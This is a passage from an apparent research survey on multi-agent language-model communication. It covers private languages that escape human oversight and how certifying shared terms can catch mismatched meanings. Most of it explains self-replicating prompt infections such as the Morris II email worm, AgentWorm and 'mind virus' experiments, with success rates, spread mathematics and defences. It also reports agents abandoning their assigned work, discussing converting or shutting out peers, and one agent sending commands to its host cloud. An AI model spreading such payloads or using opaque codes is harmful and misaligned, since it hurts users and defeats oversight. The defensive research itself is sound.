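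A settled convention can also be easy to overturn. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group, in effect a single agent among 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, groups that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

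The naming game shows how agents without a leader come to share an arbitrary usage. It rewards them only for matching, and its letters have no prior meaning to distort, so it doesn't test whether a working team would change the meaning of a word it already uses.

### Languages that develop under pressure

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task in which an invented creature called a Veyru falls ill. One agent can see the symptoms, another knows the medicine, and the creature gets worse the longer they take to communicate. Over repeated rounds, the agents moved from English to languages that people could not understand. These languages were compositional, so a message's meaning followed from the meanings of its parts, and the agents could build new words from existing pieces.

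*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which a full English sentence shrank to a five-character code, and the receiving agent still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide what they were saying.

A new language needed pressure to be brief, a capable model, and a debrief between rounds in which the agents could agree on conventions. In the naming game, by contrast, agents never discuss their choices. Passing a language on was easier, since new agents learned it from use alone and weaker models could learn a language they could not have invented. This matters for oversight because if agents agree on a code in plain English, the transcript of their debrief can serve as a glossary, but agents that learn the code by watching may leave no such record.

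Other experiments also suggest that agents seldom shorten their messages unless they are penalized for length. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that people describing pictures to each other shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while GPT-5 agents shortened theirs very little. Training can change this. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), further training on data from human conversations made models significantly better at forming conventions, even in a game they had not trained on.

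The company Emergence observed something similar in a less controlled setting, with agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models in simulated towns. Up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) gives the example of "The ledger remembers", which agents used more than 5,000 times to warn one another that their actions were on record and would affect their reputation. The same article describes much of the conversation as impenetrable on a first reading, so it is unclear how much a patient reader could understand. Downes' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) cites a linguistic study of the transcripts, which found that private slang was less common when agents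 ran on different models.

### When shorthand becomes a fault

Private conventions can be useful. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method in which agents invent compact notations for reasoning and keep the ones that give correct answers with fewer tokens. If someone can check the answer, the gain in speed may justify an unreadable derivation. In Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the GlossoGen researchers say that private conventions make it harder for overseers to detect collusion or cheating, harder to trace an error to its cause, and impossible to replace an agent with a person when necessary.

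The harder case is a convention that works for the agents that made it but misleads an agent that joins later. Suppose the reader and the summariser from the annual-report example work together for months and come to call a profit "clean" when it includes no one-off payments. Their notes get shorter, and they never misunderstand each other. Then the operator adds a new planner, which takes "clean" to mean that the auditors raised no objections. Investors read in the briefing that the accounts passed their audit, which nobody had checked. Measuring how well the first two agents coordinate would not reveal the error.

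Such a convention becomes a fault when someone who doesn't know it has to rely on the word. "Clean" was good shorthand while only two agents used it, but not once it reached a planner that had no definition, and it would be a fault for a human monitor in the same position. An ordinary word is more dangerous here than an obvious code, because a planner has a reason to ask what five meaningless characters mean, while "clean" appears to need no explanation.

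Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found a similar gap in an experiment. Two partners took turns describing an abstract figure for the other to pick from a grid of ten. After each turn, they learned whether the choice was correct. Every figure appeared once in each of five blocks.

| Partners | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description |
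|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | Fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | Fell from 58 to 56 |
| A person and a GPT-5 agent | 54% | 70% | About 30 in the last block |

The agents' poor start suggests that they developed a shared usage during the game and did not simply begin with one. They wrote in plain English but mostly described geometry, while people preferred comparisons such as "the ice skater". When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short comparisons, its descriptions became as brief as a person's. Mixed pairs then chose correctly more often, but still did significantly worse than pairs of people.

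The human players were partners who got feedback after every turn. A monitor who only reads the messages has less to learn from and could well do worse. Agent pairs do not always succeed either. Jones and colleagues cite a similar game, with pictures of baskets, in which two agents became less accurate over time.

### Certifying shared terms

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find mismatched meanings before they cause harm. In its example, one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent means any case that raises a concern, but the second thinks it means only severe ones, so the second misses cases while both believe they are following the same policy. The paper also cites a finding that o3, an OpenAI model, consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning, so a single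 model can also develop a private usage.

The method compares how two agents apply a word, without examining what goes on inside them. An operator first collects events that both agents can examine, such as posts a moderator might have to judge, and gives each event a permanent identifier. For each event, each agent then answers that the word applies, that it does not apply, or neither. A public ledger stores every answer so that outsiders can repeat the comparison.

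Let k be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and c the number on which they contradicted each other. The observed rate of contradiction is p̂ = c/k, but a small sample can look good by luck. The method therefore uses the Wilson upper bound, a standard estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be:

u = [p̂ + z²/(2k) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

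The constant z sets the level of confidence and is about 1.645 for 95%. A term is certified if u is no higher than a chosen limit τ and both agents gave definite answers on a large enough share of the events where at least one did. The second condition prevents a term from being certified because the agents stayed neutral on the hard cases. With τ at 5% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons if there are no contradictions, or 87 if there is one. Agents then use only certified terms for decisions that depend on mutual understanding, and can use other words elsewhere.

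Meanings can change after certification, so the operator repeats the test at intervals on new events and withdraws any term that fails. In a simulation where one agent's usage shifted, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when the list stayed fixed. Retesting brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the list from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation recovered some of the lost terms. In this step, the agent with more definite answers on record keeps its usage, the other adopts it, and both retake the test. This restores agreement, but using a word more often is not evidence of using it correctly.

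#### What the reductions mean

Schoenegger and colleagues report that certification reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations with two agents and six colour words:

| How far the agents' meanings differed | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number certified, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, apart from random errors | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderately | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
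| Completely | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The 96% reduction comes from the last row, where 95 of 100 runs certified no terms at all. The agents stopped misunderstanding each other mostly because they had no approved words left. Certifying nothing is the right result when meanings are random, but it detects the problem more than it fixes it. The 72% reduction in the middle row is more informative, since agents there kept nearly half their vocabulary. Because the test is cautious, it also rejected more than a third of the terms in the first row, even though both agents meant the same thing by them.

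The researchers also tried the method on two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained to moderate content according to different policies. Disagreement fell by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. The evidence is thin because the final test used 50 events and only two certified terms, "benign" and "sensitive". That allows at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% amounts to no more than three contradictions. "Harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed certification, and it is hard to see how two moderators could work together without them.

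The guarantee for single words also does not extend to their combinations, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It assumes that the test events resemble the ones agents will meet later, and that agents answer the test as they would in real use. Schoenegger and colleagues think that faking the answers would take more planning than current systems can probably manage. But they also list agents that behave differently under evaluation among the causes of mismatched meanings, and they suggest unannounced tests as a safeguard for more capable models.

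Certification measures agreement between two parties, so the reader and the summariser would pass easily on "clean". The test would expose the problem only if the planner took it too. A person monitoring the agents would also have to answer the same questions, to find out whether they and the agents mean the same thing by the term. Four agents and one monitor make ten pairs, and every term needs testing for each pair.

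## How a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent

A prompt infection usually starts with an attacker, whereas messages drift and words take on private meanings without anyone intending it. A text is a prompt infection if an agent receives it as data but obeys it as an instruction, and if obeying it includes passing it on in a form that can make the next agent do the same. The infection rate is the share of exposed agents that both obey the text and pass it on in such a form.

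### Obeying and passing on

In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent obeys the attacker's instruction but does not pass it on. Later agents may repeat the result, such as a planted recommendation, without following the instruction themselves. Mahoney, Erichson and Wei similarly distinguish an injection, which influences a single interaction, from an infection, which is designed to persist through several agents and stages of work.

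Agents can also pass on false information without obeying a planted instruction. If the report overstated the profit, all four agents would repeat the wrong figure while doing their jobs correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of agents that trade on financial markets, describes this as propagation without compromise, in which a compromised agent writes something into a shared environment and uncompromised agents amplify it. This problem needs a different remedy from planted instructions, because checking figures against a reliable source would catch the wrong profit but not an instruction planted in a report whose figures are all correct.

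It is harder to tell whether a text is a prompt infection when it persuades an agent that a claim is true and that others must hear it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread this way. In the paper's tests of long chains, an agent counts as infected only if its files contain directions likely to make it spread the idea again, so belief alone is not enough. A preference can also spread through unrelated text that contains no instruction, as in *Thought Virus*, but this is not prompt infection.

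A conventional computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through software flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) explains that each worm exploits a fixed set of flaws chosen in advance by its designer, so it fails on machines without them. A prompt infection is only text, and it can spread through software that is working as intended. It is also less predictable, because the same text may take control of a model on one run and fail on the next.

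*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also describes a worm that breaks into computers in the usual way but uses a language model to work out a new attack for each target. This is easily confused with prompt infection, but here the attacker uses the model as a tool rather than taking control of someone else's.

### The email worm of 2024

In the best-known early demonstration, *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a prompt infection that targeted email assistants. They named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The assistants store every message in a database. When an assistant has to write an email, software finds the stored messages that most resemble the task and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

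An infected email enters the database like any other and does nothing until the software retrieves it for a later task. If the model obeys the malicious instructions in it, the email it writes contains a copy of them, along with private details from other messages in the context. The recipient's assistant stores that email, and the process can repeat. Cohen and colleagues call the attack "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the term means only that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

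The infection spreads only if the software retrieves it and the model then copies it and carries out the payload. In the 2024 tests, which used 50 real emails from one researcher's account, giving Google's Gemini Pro more emails as context made it more likely to receive the infected one but less likely to comply. With 5 to 15 emails, the model always copied the infection and leaked data, but the software retrieved the infected email only 5–10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, retrieval rose to 65–100%, but the model copied the infection and leaked data at most 30% of the time. The infection spread best with 20 to 30 emails, when it reached a new host about once in every two to five emails.

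A January 2025 revision used a larger collection of emails, 100 from each of 20 Enron employees. With 20 emails in the context, the infection succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a security conference, reports that each assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At a 20% success rate, that would take about 100 emails, all to people whose assistants were not yet infected.

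Cohen and colleagues also tested how well the text survived copying by passing it through 50 chains of 20 assistants. They included it in the context at every hop so that retrieval could not fail. Up to the 11th hop, more than 90% of the copies were still exact and still leaked data. By the 20th, that share had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the size of the context. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, the library story had lost about two thirds of its marked facts after 20 hops. The two experiments used different models and different instructions. The agents relaying the story had to select what was important, while the infectious text included an order to reproduce it word for word.

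These laboratory tests, run on an assistant the researchers had written themselves, show that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email. The text was visible in the emails, so a user who approved each draft could have stopped the worm. The attack did not rely on a coding error, and when the researchers reported their findings to Google in January 2024, the company classified them as intended behaviour, then asked to meet to discuss the impact and possible defences.

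Copying leaves a trace because the model's output repeats part of its input. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that measures how much a new email overlaps with each message in the context and warns the user if the overlap looks suspicious. It caught every infected email in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. At that rate, an office whose assistants write 10,000 clean emails a day would get 150 false alarms. The filter still worked well on infections with other payloads but was less reliable on a different collection of emails. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

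### Reaching agents that never see outside content

The email worm moved between assistants belonging to different people. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how an infection moves between agents inside one application. They described the infection as having four parts. Hijacking makes an agent ignore its own instructions. The payload gives each captured agent a task suited to its role and tools. Shared data is a note that travels with the infection, and each agent can add what it finds. Self-replication makes the agent copy the whole infection into its message to the next agent.

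In an uninfected pipeline of N agents, each agent applies its own function to the text, so the result is f_N(… f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the original input and f₁ is the first agent's task. Once a malicious instruction has infected every agent, they all apply the same function, which is to follow the instruction and pass it on. Lee and Tiwari call this recursive collapse.

Replication matters because most agents in such a group have no direct contact with outsiders. In the annual-report example, only the reader opens the company's document. If an injection stops at the reader, the attacker can use only the reader's tools, which may not include access to customer records or a way to send anything out. If the injection replicates, it can spread to an agent that queries the database and adds records to the shared note, and then to an agent that can send the note to an outside address, which gives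 the attacker a combination of permissions that no single agent holds. For this reason, Lee and Tiwari reject the assumption that dividing work among agents makes a system safer in itself.

### The first systematic tests

Lee and Tiwari built an application in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents worked as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and links to malware) to make 360 pairs. A separate test of data theft used invented personal records, and the theft succeeded only if the infection took over at least three agents with different roles. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

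The researchers compared replicating infections with a simpler attack that made the first agent give the second an order but had no way to spread further. They also varied how much of the message history the agents could see. With full sharing, every agent read all of it, while with partial sharing, an agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written.

For the three simpler kinds of attack under full sharing, replication raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5, roughly tripling it. For data theft, replicating infections did better with three agents, but non-replicating ones did better in larger groups, by an average of about 8%. Lee and Tiwari suggest that theft is already complicated, and that copying the infection adds another step each agent can get wrong.

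Under partial sharing, replicating infections succeeded about 20% less often than under full sharing, and a single agent that failed to pass the infection on was enough to stop it. The simpler attack rarely captured more than two agents, so it could hardly steal data. Full sharing probably explains why replication helped so little with GPT-4o and hindered data theft, since every agent could already read the original message and copying it took effort for little benefit. Limiting what agents can see therefore makes all of these attacks harder, but leaves replication as the only one that can spread far.

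#### What "attack ignored" measured

Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o was more capable. To explain this, Lee and Tiwari sorted the failures by cause. They report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These are most likely shares of failed attacks, not of all attacks as their wording implies, because the figures come from a chart of reasons for failure. The chart's other categories, such as copying the infection incompletely or taking no action, are also ways to fail.

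The difference matters because fewer attacks failed against GPT-4o. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks failed against GPT-4o and 60 of 100 against GPT-3.5. GPT-4o would have ignored about 13 attacks and GPT-3.5 about 5, a much smaller gap than 66% to 9%. GPT-4o would still have ignored more attacks in total unless attacks failed against it less than about a seventh as often as against GPT-3.5 (0.09/0.66 ≈ 0.14).

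The chart supports only the conclusion that when an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually not followed it, while GPT-3.5 had more often tried to and made a mistake. Some of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance was incompetence, and that kind of protection disappears as models improve.

#### Simulated towns

Lee and Tiwari also built towns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 agents running on GPT-4o. One agent in each town started out infected through its system prompt, and the agents met in random pairs and talked. Agents did not share memories. Before speaking, each recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency.

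Infecting every agent took an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and 6.3 turns in the town of 20. The percentages given for the larger towns work out to about 7, 10 and 11 turns. The number of infected agents grew roughly exponentially at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

The number of turns the infection took to spread grew more slowly than the number of agents, as it would for any infection that multiplies. Lee and Tiwari conclude from this that infection becomes more efficient in larger populations, but it was no more contagious in the larger towns. If each agent has one conversation per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so the fastest possible spread takes 4 turns in a town of 10 and 6 in a town of 50. The small town was close to that limit, and the largest took nearly twice as long as its limit.

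An agent that reads an infection but does not recall it when it next speaks cannot pass it on. The email worm had the same problem with retrieval. The infection that spread throughout the towns also inflated the importance score that the model assigned to it, which made agents more likely to recall it later. Without the inflated score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

#### Tagging messages

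Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, in which software marks every agent's output so that the next agent can tell it apart from the user's words. Neither tagging nor existing defences against prompt injection were enough alone, but the researchers describe the combination as robust protection.

A tag alone does little, probably because agents in a pipeline have to follow some of one another's instructions anyway. Ye and colleagues found that tags only weakly affect how models identify the source of a text, which suggests a further limit to tagging. The combined result is encouraging, but it comes from 2024 models and attacks designed before the defence existed.

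Ordinary processing can also stop an infection. Mahoney and colleagues used automatic optimisation to search for strings that agents would preserve and pass on, then tested them in pipelines with summarising agents. The strings worked in very shallow systems but less often in systems with two or more layers, because the agents in between often diluted or removed them. Lee and Tiwari's pipelines also contained a summariser, yet their infections often got through. The two attacks were built differently, so it is unclear whether the infections or the systems explain the different results. Mahoney and colleagues conclude that attackers would need new methods, not just better versions of existing ones, to compromise larger systems.

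### When an infection grows

Whether an infection grows depends on the infection rate and on how many agents each carrier reaches. Let p be the infection rate and k the number of susceptible agents that one carrier exposes. The average number of new infections per carrier, called the reproduction number, is

R = k · p

The infection grows on average if R is above 1, so k must be greater than 1/p. Infection rates in tests on 2026 models included 55% and 17%. At 55%, the threshold is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8, so about two contacts are enough. At 17%, it is 1/0.17 ≈ 5.9, or about six contacts.

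In a strict chain, k is 1, so R can never exceed 1. The infection survives n hops with probability pⁿ. Its chance of surviving five hops is 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% if p is 55%, and about 1 in 7,000 if p is 17%. In the annual-report example, an infection that has captured the reader needs three more hops to capture the writer. It would succeed 17% of the time if p is 55%, and 0.5% of the time if p is 17%.

A shared forum is the opposite case. If every agent reads every post, one carrier exposes all N − 1 others. In a group of 1,000, an infection rate p of just over 0.1% would put R above 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that making models ten times as resistant leaves R unchanged if the number of readers also grows tenfold. It calculates that R would exceed 1 in a forum of more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model it considered. But it takes p from the success rates of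 prompt injections, which measure how often models obey an instruction, not how often they also pass it on, so the true threshold is probably higher than ten agents.

An average above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because the first few carriers may happen to infect nobody. Let q be the chance that an infection starting from one carrier dies out. For this to happen, each of the k contacts must either escape infection, with probability 1 − p, or become infected and start a line that dies out too, with probability p · q. Therefore

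q = (1 − p + p · q)ᵏ

and q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The table applies this to the two infection rates. A carrier in the fifth generation is five hops from the first one.

| Infection rate | Contacts per carrier | R | Chance that it dies out | Average carriers in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 2 | 1.10 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 55% | 5 | 2.75 | 2% | 157 |
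| 17% | 5 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.4 |
| 17% | 6 | 1.02 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 17% | 20 | 3.40 | 3% | 454 |

Just above the threshold, most infections die out, but an attacker who plants several copies has a much better chance that at least one will spread. If each infected agent contacts two others and has a 55% chance of infecting each, the chance that ten separate infections all die out is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%.

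An infection's spread depends on all the contacts an agent makes while infected, so lasting memory is important because it can keep the agent infected for longer. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a population in which operators clean a fraction γ of infected agents in each interaction cycle, after which those agents can be reinfected. If γ is 5%, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. At an infection rate of 17%, it then needs to meet only one susceptible agent about every three cycles for the infection to grow.

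In this model, k is the number of contacts per cycle, and the number of infected agents settles at

I* = N · (1 − γ_c/β_c), where β_c = ln(1 + k · p) and γ_c = −ln(1 − γ).

The two logarithms convert the rates per cycle into continuous rates, and the infection persists if β_c is greater than γ_c. With five contacts per cycle and the infection rates measured in *AgentWorm*, β_c is 21 to 32 times γ_c when operators clean 5% of carriers per cycle. If they clean half of carriers per cycle, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the formula predicts that 36% to 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. These are projections for a network in which every agent has the same number of contacts, and the cleaning rates are assumptions.

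### What the arithmetic assumes

The threshold describes the start of an outbreak, when nearly all of a carrier's contacts are uninfected. Later, many contacts are already infected, so R falls. With five contacts and a 55% chance of infecting each, R starts at 2.75 and falls below 1 once about 64% of agents are carriers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this decline among agents. It also found that a few agents caused most of the infections, with the top three directly infecting 19, 16 and 12 others. R averages over these differences, but for the same R, an infection that spreads unevenly is more likely to die out early, because a typical carrier infects few agents or none.

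The formula pⁿ also assumes that the infection rate stays the same at every hop, but the email worm's rate fell. An infection that has lost its exact wording will not regain it, so if 90% of copies survived 11 hops, the average success rate per hop was 0.9^(1/11), or about 99%. At that rate, about 83% would have survived 20 hops, but the measured figure was 40–80%. Something made later copies more fragile, so a forecast based on the first few hops would have been too high.

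Finally, the calculations treat each exposure as independent, but agents that run on the same model with similar instructions are likely to all be infected or all resist. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 55% could mean that an infection always works on 55% of models and never on the rest. If every agent in a chain ran on the same randomly chosen model, the infection would then have a 55% chance of surviving five hops, rather than the 5% implied by independence.

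## What helps an infection spread and what stops it

The infection rates of 55% and 17% in these calculations come from one experiment, which used the same set of malicious texts for both. The rates differed because of where an infected agent had saved the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the experiment as part of a study of how ideas spread between agents. They found that the infection rate also depends on the model, what the text asks for, and whether the agent has anything else to do.

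### Persuasion and infection

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied agents that persuade one another in conversation, and they call an idea that spreads this way a mind virus. This may not be infection in Lee and Tiwari's sense, because an agent persuaded by another agent may not have mistaken data for an instruction. Agents in a team are supposed to change course when another agent gives them a good reason.

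Most of the texts in this study still count as infections because they tell the agent to save them and pass them on, as well as arguing for a view. When the software later clears the agent's context, only the saved text remains. The agent then reads it as part of its own notes or standing instructions, without the conversation that led it to agree. An outsider's message has become an instruction that no operator approved, even if the agent agreed with the argument at the time. If an agent comes to share a belief and mentions it to others on its own initiative, that is ordinary influence, which the first of the study's two experiments does not separate from infection.

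### Six agents on one project

In that experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. The researchers infected one of them through its system prompt and allowed it only to send messages. The other five could edit files, run programs, take tasks from a queue and keep a memory file. In the fully connected version, the infected agent could write to all five. In the other version, it could write to only one, which could write to the rest, so the idea needed two hops to reach them.

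The researchers tested two mostly harmless causes (whale welfare and AI welfare) and two harmful ones (one country's dominance over the world and AI's dominance over people). To find effective texts, they had Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, rewrite candidates over several generations, keeping the ones that spread best.

At the end of each run, the agents learned that their context was about to be cleared and got one last turn to write to their memory files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each file from 0 to 3 for commitment to the cause, and only a 3 counted as infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also tried judging the conversations, but agents sometimes expressed agreement in messages without properly adopting the idea.

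This test measures whether agents adopt a cause more than whether they pass it on, so its results are not infection rates in the sense used here. To score 3 on whales, an agent had to propose its own actions or arguments, or build something for the cause. An agent that only retold the story and asked others to pass it on scored 1, even though an infection can spread through such agents.

The harmless causes spread on nearly every model. DeepSeek V3.2 was not counted as adopting AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file. AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent had only one contact, adoption was low because the idea usually failed at the second hop. Some of this failure may have occurred because the researchers had selected the texts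 in fully connected groups, which never required a second hop.

Converted agents changed what they did. One team on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing code to translate whale calls. In a Gemini team that took up the cause of AI dominance, agents dropped their assigned work. Across the trials with harmful causes, agents often discussed converting or shutting out those that had not joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had both started uninfected. The most serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it.

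### Chains of short meetings

The second experiment represents a large, loose network whose agents meet briefly and then forget the meeting. Two agents in separate, isolated environments could exchange messages for ten turns each. Each had an empty memory file and an instruction file, which it could edit and which the software loaded into its system prompt at the start of every session. This setup imitates OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents.

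After each meeting, a judge model checked the new agent's files for the text and for directions to spread it again. The researchers then cleared every infected agent's context and paired the agent with new ones. To keep the number of meetings from growing exponentially, they ran a fixed number at each hop, divided among the current carriers. They estimated the infection rate at each hop as the share of new agents infected.

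Besides the causes, the researchers tested four payloads that called for an action: writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency into a file, secretly marking the user's code, deleting the user's files, and running an installer from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the average infection rate stayed roughly constant.

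#### Where the text is stored

Most infected agents saved the text in their instruction file, and the rest in other files. The table shows what happened when these agents interacted with a new agent.

| Carrier | Share of later carriers | New agent infected | Carrier did not spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
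| Text in the instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Text in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% came from how often carriers tried to spread the text. Carriers with the text in their instruction file tried in about 77% of meetings, and the others in about 31%. When carriers tried, they succeeded 71% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. An agent sees its instruction file from the start of a session, but it may never open another file, or may dismiss what it finds there.

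The agents chose where to save the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. An agent that kept the text out of its instruction file may have been less convinced by it, or may have received a weaker version. Even so, the high rate of failed attempts suggests that an operator could greatly slow this kind of infection by stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions.

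#### Models and payloads

The coding experiment suggested that more capable models resist harmful ideas better, but in the chains, susceptibility did not simply decline with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its own instruction file, it refused, removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding experiment, but in the chains it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model.

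The two most resistant models treated self-replication itself as a sign of something wrong. A capable model that doesn't do this may be better at carrying out the infection's instructions, as GPT-4o was in Lee and Tiwari's tests. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose their texts by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so low rates on other models could be partly due to the texts suiting them badly. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is firmer, because a separate search for texts that would work on it also failed.

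Harmful payloads spread less well than harmless ones, but agents can resist only the harm they recognise. In the chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread a harmful ideology but did spread the instruction to delete files, which the text presented as useful. A payload designed to steal secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 and sometimes worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

The infectious texts also had a recognisable style. Whatever their payload, many used language about consciousness, resonance or networks out of science fiction. Texts that Kimi K2.5 wrote before any selection used most of these themes about as often, so much of the style comes from the model that wrote them. Removing the style usually weakened the harmful ideologies, but the results for harmless causes and for actions were mixed. A filter for this style would catch these texts but could miss an infection by a different author.

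#### Idle and busy agents

The infection rate was lower when agents had coding tasks, and higher when a new agent's instruction file was blank than when it held OpenClaw's default text. The tasks helped mostly because infected agents worked on their project files instead of passing the text on. This protection is weak, because the text stays in the agent's files and the agent may spread it later, when it has less to do. The teams in the coding experiment also had work to do, and some abandoned it. Giving agents a distinctive character, such as a pirate or a Zen master, did not protect them from the action payloads.

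### The worm built for OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw itself, which had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The text could reach an agent on a web page, in an add-on package from a public marketplace, or in a direct message from an infected agent. The researchers tested each combination of these three routes, three payloads and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text in its instructions, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the text on while answering an ordinary request.

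The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded 82% of the time when delivered through add-on packages, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. Agents may screen messages from strangers more strictly than software they have been told to install. Once the attack text was in an agent's instructions, no agent removed it in 90 tests of five restarts each.

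The 63% figure allows up to three attempts on each agent, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 46%. Further attempts helped less than independent attempts would have. With Kimi K2.5, success rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% within three, whereas three independent attempts would have reached 1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53%. Some combinations of route and payload were probably much harder than others, so an agent that had refused once was more likely than average to refuse again.

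The payload affected success in *AgentWorm*'s trials, although the paper concludes that only the route matters. In 750 trials of each, a payload that collected information about the computer succeeded 69% of the time, one that wasted computing resources 62%, and one that let an attacker send new commands 57%. With that many trials, a 12-point gap is far too large to be chance. The remote-command payload did worst on average but best on Minimax-M2.5, which agrees with the finding that models differ in what they recognise as harmful.

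### Retelling and exact copying

Papadopoulos and colleagues sent their ideological texts through chains of up to ten hops, and some texts kept spreading while their ideology faded. To measure the two separately, the researchers had a judge model check the agents' files for instructions to spread the text, and they asked the agents questions designed to bring out the ideology. In one chain, a text about American dominance turned into concern for the type of computer the agents were running on. In another, a demand for AI rights became a custom of treating each new agent as real.

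Part of the cause is the same loss that happens when agents relay a news story in their own words. The agents also softened the text by blending it with their default instructions to be helpful. Unlike a news story, though, the text included directions to spread it, and the experiment continued only with agents whose files still contained directions to spread something. Each hop therefore selected for versions that kept such directions, even if they had lost the original ideology.

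Exact copying prevents the loss of the payload because it keeps the payload together with the directions to spread it. The search for better texts led to this solution without outside direction, producing texts that told agents to copy them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole instruction file with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this less readily and tended to pass on separate files instead.

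*AgentWorm* found a similar advantage for copying, in chains of at most five hops:

| Route | Average length of chain | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on package | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Message written out by each agent | 3.0 hops | 74% |

Packages and web pages stay the same no matter how many agents refer to them, but messages changed as agents rewrote them, and commands softened into suggestions. This rewriting reduced the spread in *AgentWorm* but not in the ideological chains, probably because the two studies defined infection differently. *AgentWorm* required a specific text in a specific file, while Papadopoulos and colleagues counted anything likely to spread further.

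Agents did not always copy a payload exactly, even when it included an instruction to do so. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action payloads for 20 hops, and all four survived. Two stayed mostly identical to the original, while the other two accumulated changes. They then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, and some infected more agents than the original had. An infection rate measured over 50 meetings can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the lead of the best of several versions may be partly luck. Still, the result means an infection could become more infectious without an attacker's help if it spread for long enough.

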